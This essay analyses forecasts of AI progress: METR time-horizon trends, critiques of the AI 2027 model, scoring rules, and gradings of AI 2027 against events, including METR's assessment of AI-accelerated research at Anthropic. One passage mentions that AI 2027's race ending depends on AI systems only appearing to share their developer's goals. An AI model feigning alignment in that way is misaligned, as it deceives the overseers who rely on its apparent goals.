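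Some of the recent acceleration came from a change in the tasks. In January METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend line steeper, although the models hadn't changed. METR considers the new set better, but it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours and estimated the times for the rest.

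A mistake in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon in February was 6 hours, the forecast needs one more doubling, which adds three to seven months depending on the row. The required success rate could matter more. Few employers would give a month of work to a system that fails half the time. If they want 80% success, and the horizon at that level is a fifth as long, reaching 167 hours takes another 2.3 doublings, or ten more months at the 131-day rate.

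METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. By early October 2026, the fastest trend in the table would put the horizon at roughly 75 hours and the slowest at roughly 27. Both are beyond what the tasks can reliably measure, so METR can't yet tell which trend has continued. If the horizon reached a working month in early 2027, there might be no reliable measurement to confirm it.

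The calculation also gives only a time horizon in hours. A system that can do month-long programming tasks might still be too unreliable, or too poor at choosing what to work on, for a company to replace its engineers with it. Predicting when a company could do so takes further assumptions, which a forecaster can write down as a causal model.

### The dispute over AI 2027's model

A causal model of AI progress calculates a date from inputs such as computing power and research effort. It can include the feedback expected from automated AI research. Its author gives each uncertain quantity a range, a computer draws values from the ranges thousands of times, and the resulting dates form a distribution. The distribution depends on the author's choice of equations and ranges, though it may look like a measurement.

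Kokotajlo and colleagues published such a model with AI 2027. In one of its methods, they extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length needed for a "superhuman coder". For many of the runs, they assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model, aimed mainly at this accelerating curve.

A numerical example illustrates the objection. If the horizon's first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time for any number of doublings can't exceed 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The first ten doublings take about 33 months and the next ten take only 11, whereas at a constant 5 months per doubling, each set of ten would take 50 months. Ten doublings multiply the horizon by 1,024, so on the accelerating curve, a thousandfold mistake about current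 systems or about the level required might move the date by less than a year. The date then depends mostly on the assumed 10% and very little on what AI systems can do today.

titotal argued that the authors had given too little reason for this curve and that it fitted METR's earlier measurements badly. He also examined their other method, which started from the date when AI would reach the top score on a research-engineering benchmark. The authors had described fitting a curve to past scores, but titotal found that their simulation took the date from their own estimate instead.

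The authors accepted some of the errors and corrected them, but they defended the idea of acceleration. They argued that a system that can work alone for a year may need few new skills to work for two, whereas going from one hour to two may require several. They also said that their published dates reflected their own judgement as well as the model's output.

The reply is a fair reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't justify choosing 10% per doubling over, say, 5% or 2%. With 2%, the limit in the example above would be 250 months instead of 50. titotal's critique shows only that the model gave weak support for an early date. Coding could still be automated early for reasons that the model didn't capture.

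The group replaced the model that December. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. The project attributed much of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The dispute had centred on a different assumption, which suggests that a model of this kind contains many assumptions that can shift its forecast.

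*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the new model still relied on METR's measurements to estimate how much *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) a company would need to build an Automated Coder. The weaknesses of METR's scale, including the lack of reliable readings at long horizons, could therefore still affect the forecast.

### Stating the conditions and the spread

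Readers often omit a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. The 2047 date was conditional on science continuing without major disruption, so a respondent who expected a world war in the 2030s was supposed to disregard it when answering. An official who wants the actual chance of such machines by 2047 has to allow for wars and other disruptions separately.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast year for AGI was 2050. Someone who holds both views gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so their overall median must be later than 2050. A headline saying that experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050 would therefore be wrong.

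A single year is a poor summary of a forecast because it hides the forecaster's uncertainty. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A government deciding whether to prepare at once would learn more from the 25% chance by 2027 than from the median year of 2034. Alexander forecasts adoption separately, giving a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them.

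A published spread would also have shown that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before AI 2027 came out, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains.

### Scoring the answers

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.8², or 0.64. Someone who gives 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

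The rule rewards people for stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 100%, she has a 70% chance of a perfect 0 and a 30% chance of a 1, the worst possible score, so her expected score is 0.30.

Besides calibration, the score also measures *discrimination*, the ability to tell which events will happen and which won't. Suppose three of ten questions resolve "yes". Ana gives every question 30%. Ben gives 60% to five of them, including the three that happen, and 0% to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, since three in ten of Ana's 30% events happened and three in five of Ben's 60% events did. Ana scores 0.21 on average and Ben scores 0.12, because Ben could partly tell which events were coming.

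The forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015 showed that some people have this skill. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the results of Tetlock's winning team. A forecaster who was 80% confident and right 80% of the time, with a score of 0.16, would have finished around the middle. The best individual in the second year scored the equivalent of roughly 0.07. The tournament used an older version of the score, which doubles the values for yes-or-no questions.

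The top 2% of participants each year earned the title of *superforecaster*, and about 70% of them kept it the following year. Very few would have kept it if the rankings had depended on luck alone. Superforecasters were more accurate when forecasting 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were at 100 days.

Forecasters' scores can be compared fairly only if they answered the same questions. A forecaster who sticks to easy questions, such as whether a company will still exist next week, will get an excellent score without much skill. The tournament's organisers avoided this by choosing events that they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening.

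### How forecasts of AI have turned out

Early predictions of AI are hard to score because most include a date but no probability or precise definition. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 of them in 2012. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed.

This is good evidence that people are comfortable predicting that AI is 15 to 25 years away. It is weaker evidence against today's forecasts, which include probabilities and can use measured trends. But the habit may persist, since the 2024 survey's date of 2042 was 18 years away when researchers answered.

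More recent forecasts can be scored. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts forecast disasters up to 2100 and answered questions that would resolve within a few years. In 2025, the institute published a follow-up on how the shorter-term questions had turned out. One was whether AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level results in July 2025.

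| Forecast made in 2022 | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 |
| Subject experts | 8.6% | (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 |
| Even odds, for comparison | 50% | (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 |

Both groups did badly, though the experts did slightly better. The Brier score understates the difference between them because it barely distinguishes small probabilities. Someone who had given the medal a 0.1% chance would have scored 0.998, little worse than the superforecasters, despite thinking it 23 times less likely than they did. A logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, shows the differences more clearly. The experts score 2.5, the superforecasters 3.8 and the person who said 0.1% scores 6.9.

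The tournament also had questions about three AI benchmarks, and progress on those was faster than expected too, which makes it less likely that the outcome given a 2.3% chance was just bad luck. Across the four AI questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The four misjudgments are closer to one mistake than to four, because better language models raised all the results at once. They still show that excellent general forecasters can misjudge AI, and that knowing the subject helped somewhat.

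The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel may be repeating the error. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The finding is interim because the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 haven't resolved. If it is right, the public would probably do worse, because the panel's public respondents expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts, according to Portfolio. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

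A forecaster who corrects for past underestimates of benchmark progress should make forecasts earlier only for similar questions. Benchmarks have clear scores that developers can work towards, but a forecast of how quickly hospitals will adopt AI could easily be too early.

### When the main event happens only once

Because AGI will arrive at most once, nobody can build up a record of forecasting it. Suppose Alexander's 25% chance of AGI by 2027 refers to the end of that year, and a sceptic gives the same event 1%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, Alexander scores 0.06 and the sceptic scores 0.0001, which is better. But the sceptic gave that outcome a 99% chance and Alexander gave it 75%, so it was only 1.3 times as likely on the sceptic's view, and a neutral judge should barely change their mind about whom to trust. If AGI has arrived, that outcome was 25 times as likely on Alexander's view.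 AGI's arrival would therefore count much more heavily against sceptics than each year without it counts against early forecasts.

People can instead judge forecasters by their record on questions that resolve sooner, but this works only if the skill carries over. Kokotajlo thought much of it would, because good tournament forecasters did well across quite varied questions and used habits that help with any subject, such as starting from how often similar events have happened. But there may be no events similar to AGI.

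Tetlock, Lu and Mellers wrote *False Dichotomy Alert* after Nassim Taleb and others called their forecasting tournaments useless for rare catastrophes. They replied that the tournaments were never meant for such events, and that nobody had tested whether superforecasters could judge them well. They expect training and selection to help less as events become rarer, but don't know how quickly the benefit shrinks. Finding out directly could take centuries, because forecasters would need many events with a chance of, say, one in a thousand, and there would still be only one run of history to check against.

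They still think the attempt is worthwhile, because governments have to choose which threats to prepare for. They ask what an American president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic the next year from 1% to 10%, and whether a record of the briefers' accuracy would have made action more likely. A record of accuracy on short-range questions can't prove that the 10% was right, but it is a better reason to take the estimate seriously than the briefers' job titles are.

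Even short-range forecasting questions about AI lose their usefulness. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often *saturate* within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Test questions also leak into training data, which raises scores without raising ability. A five-year forecast about a current benchmark may therefore prove correct but reveal little, because everyone who predicted a high score will be right, whether they expected it in six months or four years.

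Question writers can reduce the problem by asking when a system will first reach a score, instead of what it will score in a distant year. They can also use tests whose organisers keep adding new problems, or choose outcomes with no maximum, such as the cost of completing a real software project. Sarma and colleagues want independent organisations to run such tests and to compare influential forecasting models with events. That comparison would have been useful in 2025, when an outside blogger found that part of a widely read model had no effect on its results.

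## Checking a scenario against events

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put dates and numbers into AI 2027 so that people could check it later. By November 2026, nineteen months of the story had overlapped with real events. Anyone checking a best-guess scenario like this one can compare four things with what happened:

- *Dated quantities*, such as the leading company earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025.
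- *The order of events*. In AI 2027, AI systems overtake the best programmers before they overtake the best researchers.
- *The mechanism*, meaning what causes what. Progress in AI 2027 speeds up because AI systems do more and more of the research.
- *The behaviour of companies and governments*, such as OpenBrain's decision to concentrate on AI that helps with AI research.

A scenario can be wrong about the date and still right about the mechanism. Suppose AI systems speed up AI research just as AI 2027 describes, but in 2031. A government that had prepared to slow down automated research would have prepared for the right thing, four years early. If superintelligence instead arrived in 2027 because a few people had thought of a much better design, the scenario would be right about the date but wrong about the mechanism, and a government that had been tracking how much research AI systems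 do would have had no warning.

Quantities are the easiest of the four to check, and the mechanism is the hardest, because different mechanisms can produce the same numbers. AI 2027 predicts high revenue in 2025, but high revenue also fits a future in which AI is a popular product that never does much research.

### The pace multiplier

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what happened that year. They summarised the numerical predictions with a *pace multiplier*, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario described. A multiplier of 1 means progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

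For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI got there in October. The rise took six months instead of the predicted two, so the multiplier is 2/6, or 33%. A few weeks make a big difference to the grade over such a short period, and someone who reads "June" as the end of June and counts in days would get nearly 50%.

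The other predictions gave mixed results:

| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% by mid-2025, 81% by the end of the year |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
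| How much AI speeds up AI software research | A steady rise from early 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the authors had thought it was at the start |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The aggregates they displayed ranged from 58% to 66%. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

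The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Suppose a scenario makes three predictions about computing power, all at 100% pace, and one about coding, at 40%. The average over the four predictions is 85%, but the average over the two categories is 70%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about how capable it will make AI systems. That reason is sensible and not self-serving, since it gave them the lower grade of 65%, but another reasonable choice would have given 75% or 84%.

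Dividing an event's waiting time in the scenario by the multiplier gives an adjusted waiting time, and so a date. An event 24 months into the scenario comes after 24/0.65, or about 37 months, if progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace. The table shows this calculation for an event that AI 2027 would place in April 2027.

| Pace | Months after April 2025 | Date of the event |
|---|---|---|
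| 100% | 24 | April 2027 |
| 84% | 29 | September 2027 |
| 75% | 32 | December 2027 |
| 65% | 37 | May 2028 |
| 58% | 41 | September 2028 |

In AI 2027, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up all of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for this gave a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

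In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note with a preliminary estimate, based on newer data, that the pace was about 75%. February's mean over individual predictions was the same figure, but it measures something else. For the event in the table, changing the pace from 65% to 75% makes the date five months earlier.

All these dates assume that reality follows the scenario's path at a constant fraction of its speed. That is a big assumption for AI 2027, because its later events differ in kind from its earlier ones. In its account of 2025, AI agents improve and companies build data centres, which many people who reject the scenario also expected. The extraordinary events come in 2027 and depend on AI systems taking over research. Grading the 2025 predictions therefore tests only the least disputed part of the scenario. Benchmark scores advanced at 65% of the scenario's speed, but that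 is no particular reason to expect a takeoff to do the same.

### How much the grade depends on the grader

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work. They decided what counted as a prediction, how to measure it and how to weight it, and each decision could change the result.

By the end of 2025, METR's measurement of the time horizon at 80% success was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the project's April 2025 model. But the project's published graph contained an error, and growth was only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures. The lower one seems fairer, because readers in 2025 could judge the forecast only by the curve they had seen.

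The figure for AI's effect on research may understate progress. When AI 2027 came out, METR had not yet published its experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and AI 2027 overestimated how much AI was already helping. In replies to readers of the grading, the AI Futures Project said that AI's contribution had grown significantly during 2025, but from a lower starting point. Suppose a scenario has AI speeding up research by 20% at the start of a year and 40% at the end, while the true figures are 0% and 20%. The increase matches the prediction, but a grader who looks only at the level will see that the true figure at the end of the year equals the scenario's figure at the start, and may conclude that there has been no progress.

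Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. Companies did advertise AI agents as personal assistants, few people used them, and specialised coding agents did much better. The scenario wrongly put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it, while the real gap between the top American companies looked more like zero to two months. One reader asked how they could grade this prediction without saying which company was ahead.

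Some of the correct predictions deserve little credit. AI 2027 says that OpenBrain has a written document setting out how its models should behave, but leading companies already had such documents in April 2025, as Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge. A grader could allow for this by counting how many of the predictions someone would have got right by assuming that nothing would change.

Other statements are too vague to grade or concern things nobody can yet measure. A reader commenting on a copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that benchmarks and revenue get rigorous grades, while a claim that a model is aligned can't get one until something goes badly wrong. This gap is serious because AI 2027's race ending depends on whether OpenBrain's systems only appear to share its goals.

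People outside the project have also graded the scenario. In autumn 2025, six months after the scenario was published, *Checking in on AI-2027* put progress about one month behind it, which is roughly 83% of the scenario's pace.

A much more detailed check, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, tracks 53 predictions. Its author works on AI adoption in Hamburg and is not connected to the AI 2027 team.

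| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27 of 53, or 51%. If we leave out the predictions that are still emerging or not yet testable, 27 of 31, or 87%, are on schedule or better. Neither percentage means much without the other. AI agents gather the tracker's evidence and draft its updates, although a person approves each change of status. The tracker also uses the AI Futures Project's grading as one of its reference points, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

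The tracker shows that events happened in a different order from the one in AI 2027. Most of the scenario's capability predictions were running late, but several of its security predictions came early. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own, about a year before OpenBrain's second major model gains that ability in the scenario, in early 2027. A single multiplier such as "65% pace" can't show this difference, and a government that postponed its work on cyber defence because of that figure would have been making a mistake.

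FutureSearch, a forecasting group, reached a similar view of Mythos in its retrospective. The group isn't fully independent, because its forecasters had adapted AI 2027's models before publication and contributed their own estimates. But they had given later dates than AI 2027 did and had found the scenario far-fetched, so they had no obvious reason to be generous. A year on, they thought many of the scenario's specific predictions had come alarmingly close.

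### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these gradings could reveal much about the mechanism, because most of the evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research is inside the companies. Anthropic let METR look at some of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, followed interviews with staff and about 11 weeks of access to internal data, including results from unreleased models.

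METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Some accounts of the assessment give a range of 1.3 to 3 instead. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR gave both ranges, the narrower one for the index and the wider one for its overall judgement that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A wider range makes sense for the overall judgement, since the index is only one measure of what the models can do.

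METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, about 80% by a very uncertain estimate. For the most part, Anthropic's researchers were using AI as an assistant, and the models were not yet doing research by themselves.

This is the best public evidence so far that AI 2027's mechanism is operating, but outsiders can check very little of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other companies go faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material. Readers can therefore see some support for the 1.9, but they have to trust METR on the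 80%, which is the number that bears on the mechanism.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to appear to be progressing quickly. It also had a reason to avoid looking reckless, since its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though companies give it free use of their models.

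METR's figure for the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. People outside the companies may therefore be checking scenarios against data that are several months old.

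METR also listed reasons why its estimate could be wrong. The index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. If the normal rate were 20% higher than the one METR used for comparison, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

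Companies' own reports can also understate progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. METR concluded that the public version of the risk report, published in August, understated the acceleration taking place.

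### How AI 2027 can be behind and overtaken

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, compared it with AI 2027. They estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Simple arithmetic gives much the same answer, since 80% of the extra speed is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and adding that to the original speed of 1 gives about 1.7. AI 2027 doesn't reach this level of AI-driven acceleration until five months later, so on this measure events were ahead of the scenario.

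METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't necessarily contradict the grading, which in July still put progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace, because the two figures have different baselines. The 75% compares the real world with AI 2027, while the 1.9 compares Anthropic with its own past. Neither can be converted into the other without knowing how fast progress in the scenario was meant to be by late 2026.

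AI can also be behind a scenario in capability but ahead of it in rate of progress. Suppose a scenario has capability rising by 10 points in its first year, 10 in its second and 17 in its third, when AI starts to speed up research. In reality, capability rises by 6 points in the first year and, because the speed-up comes early, by 12 in the second. After two years it has risen by 18 points, compared with 20 in the scenario, but it is rising by 12 points a year where the scenario had 10. If it kept rising by 12 points a year, it would fall further behind in the third year, but if the acceleration continued, it could overtake the scenario.

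The acceleration can refer to software research alone or to all progress in capability, which also depends on computing power. The 1.7 figure refers to all progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in February that AI 2027 had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Suppose half of normal progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If AI makes the algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast and computing power grows at its old rate, overall progress is (1.9 + 1)/2, or 1.45, times as fast. By that calculation, 1.7 is well above what AI 2027 had for the end of the year.

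Cotra makes the same argument in reverse, estimating that algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where researchers' work and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in the work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's figures, she assumes algorithms improve two to three times as fast, which implies that researchers work four to nine times as fast. She then raises this to about ten, because good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. That is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but her estimate could easily have come out at half or twice as much, so the match is less impressive than it looks.

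The five-month lead is also uncertain. At the bottom of METR's wider range, overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone would make progress only about 1.24 times as fast, which would put its effect on research behind the scenario again. METR also studied only one company, Anthropic. AI 2027 is about the leading company, so the comparison is fair if Anthropic is in the lead, but the evidence doesn't show that its rivals have sped up similarly.

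The project's recent forecasts did worse on this measure than its old scenario. Less than three months before METR's assessment, the most aggressive forecast from the project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Lifland and his colleagues called the result very unexpected and moved their forecast dates much earlier.

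### How "What 2026 Looks Like" fared

Kokotajlo's shorter scenario from August 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like", can be checked against more years of events. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded its statements about 2022, 2023 and 2024.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
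| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

This grading is a better test than the successes Kokotajlo's own team picked out, because it includes the failures. Getting 19 of 35 statements right is impressive for someone writing before ChatGPT existed, and the grader thought so too. It is hard to say how impressive, because the grading doesn't include a comparison with another forecaster and one person decided what counted as a prediction.

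The share of correct statements fell each year, and five of the seven errors are in 2024. A scenario written forward in time should become less accurate each year, since every year depends on the years before it. The February grading of AI 2027 covers only its first nine months, which are the easiest to get right. If AI 2027 follows the same pattern, its later statements will be less accurate than its early ones.

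### Judging exploratory scenarios

A pace multiplier makes no sense for a set of exploratory scenarios, because the authors never said that any one of them would happen. People can still ask whether the set covered what actually happened.

A set of scenarios can pass the test of containing the actual outcome just by covering a wide range. The OECD's range is so wide that almost any outcome will fall inside it, although METR's measurements had already exceeded the slow end in the month of publication. The climate scenarios also passed, because emissions stayed close to the highest pathway for fifteen years, but that gave planners little information about the rest of the century.

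A stricter version of the test uses events instead of ranges. Ten years after publication, someone could list the developments that mattered most to governments and count how many appeared in at least one of the stories. The Centre for Future Generations might have missed a Take-off with many leading developers if DeepSeek's models had appeared only after it published its scenarios.

A set of scenarios should also help people recognise which future they are in. Planners do this with *signposts*, observable events named in advance that would show which scenario is coming about. A good signpost is much more likely in one scenario than in the others. Suppose a planner thinks a slow future and a fast one are equally likely, and an event has a 90% chance of happening in the fast one and a 30% chance in the slow one. If the event happens, the fast future becomes three times as likely as the slow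 one, so its probability rises from 50% to 75%. If the event had a 90% chance in both, the probabilities would not change. Weak effects on employment are a poor signpost in 2026 because people who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect gradual change both predicted them.

METR's assessment can be used to test one of the Centre's drivers, whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. If this refers to researchers' work, Cotra's estimate of about tenfold suggests that Anthropic has already passed the threshold. If it refers to better algorithms, her estimate of 2.5 to 3 is on the borderline. If it refers to overall capability, a doubling isn't enough. The question is an excellent choice because so many of the Centre's scenarios depend on the answer, but planners would need a more exact definition to use it as a signpost.

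The evidence is weakest on the most important question about an exploratory set of scenarios, which is whether people who used it made better decisions. The usual example is a single company, Shell in the 1970s. The experiments by Phadnis and colleagues measured how experts' opinions changed, but not whether the new opinions were better.

Results alone can't show whether a scenario led to a good decision. A government that stockpiles chips because of a scenario about Taiwan may have decided well even if no war comes. Researchers could test this more fairly by giving half of a group of officials the scenarios and the other half an ordinary briefing of the same length, then asking them all to write a plan. Judges who didn't know which officials had read what could then assess how well each plan would work in several futures that neither group had seen. This would still test only the plans,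 and officials may not carry out a good plan.

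## Revising scenarios and forecasts when evidence arrives

A forecaster who changes her mind only has to publish a new probability with its date. For example, she might have given automated AI research a 25% chance by the end of 2027 and now think 40% is right. The old 25% stays on record, and anyone can still score it.

A scenario is harder to revise than a single dated forecast because its events depend on each other. In AI 2027, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project conceded that this probably hadn't happened. Moving the merger to 2028 wouldn't be enough to repair the story, because OpenBrain's fear of a strong Chinese rival keeps it from slowing down in 2027. A revised scenario would need a branch that keeps China's projects separate and shows what OpenBrain does then.

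Planners with a set of scenarios that carry probabilities can move some probability from one scenario to another without editing either. If events have ruled a scenario out, as happened to the OECD's scenario of stalled progress, the planners need a new one.

Authors who update a scenario should leave the original text unchanged. Kokotajlo and colleagues kept AI 2027 as published and put their November 2025 clarification in a dated note, with a link to their latest forecasts. If they had quietly changed the dates in the story, nobody could have graded the original forecast.

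A scenario takes so much work to rewrite that it can be out of date before it is published. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing AI 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept the story in 2027 partly because he still thought that year the most likely and partly because changing it "would be annoying". Scott Alexander suggested treating AI 2027 as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was roughly a four in five chance that events would move more slowly.

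A scenario can help its author revise a forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo first checks that events are still following the AI 2027 scenario, then adjusts his dates according to how fast events are moving relative to it. A pace of 75% gave mid-2027 for the Automated Coder, and 60% gave early 2028. The method gives no date for anything that has diverged from the scenario, such as China's response.

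### The AI Futures Project's dates

The project's forecasts are easy to misquote because the milestone changes from one announcement to the next. An Automated Coder can replace a company's programmers, and a Superhuman AI Researcher can replace its researchers too. What the project calls AGI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. These are the medians of its two main forecasters:

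| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
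| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that the medians, already later than 2027 when the scenario was published, kept moving later during 2025. Lifland moved his median to 2033 in July, after corrections to the original model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. By November, Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030" because progress seemed slower than in the scenario.

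According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model that December forecast full coding automation three to five years later than before, more because of better modelling than new evidence about AI. Kokotajlo found it intuitively hard to believe that the Automated Coder was more than five years away, but he mostly went with the model.

The forecast dates then moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the change mainly by measurements. METR had revised its task set, and three newly tested models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo now estimated the current doubling time of the time horizon at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5, instead of 5.5.

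One reason was that Kokotajlo changed his judgement of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need at 80% success. He cut it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the forecast forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total shift in his median. The effect is smaller if doublings speed up, as the project expects. People outside the project cannot check this judgement as easily as they can check the measurements.

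The dates moved only slightly in August. The main change was a new method, in which the project estimated how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and then extended the trend. Kokotajlo put the current speed at 2 times normal, an excess of 1. He thought the excess doubled every 5 months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed, an excess of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The full model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, gave an earlier date.

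The starting figure is uncertain. A METR study had found speeds of only 1.04 to 1.2 times normal, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would move the simple calculation's date to about May 2029.

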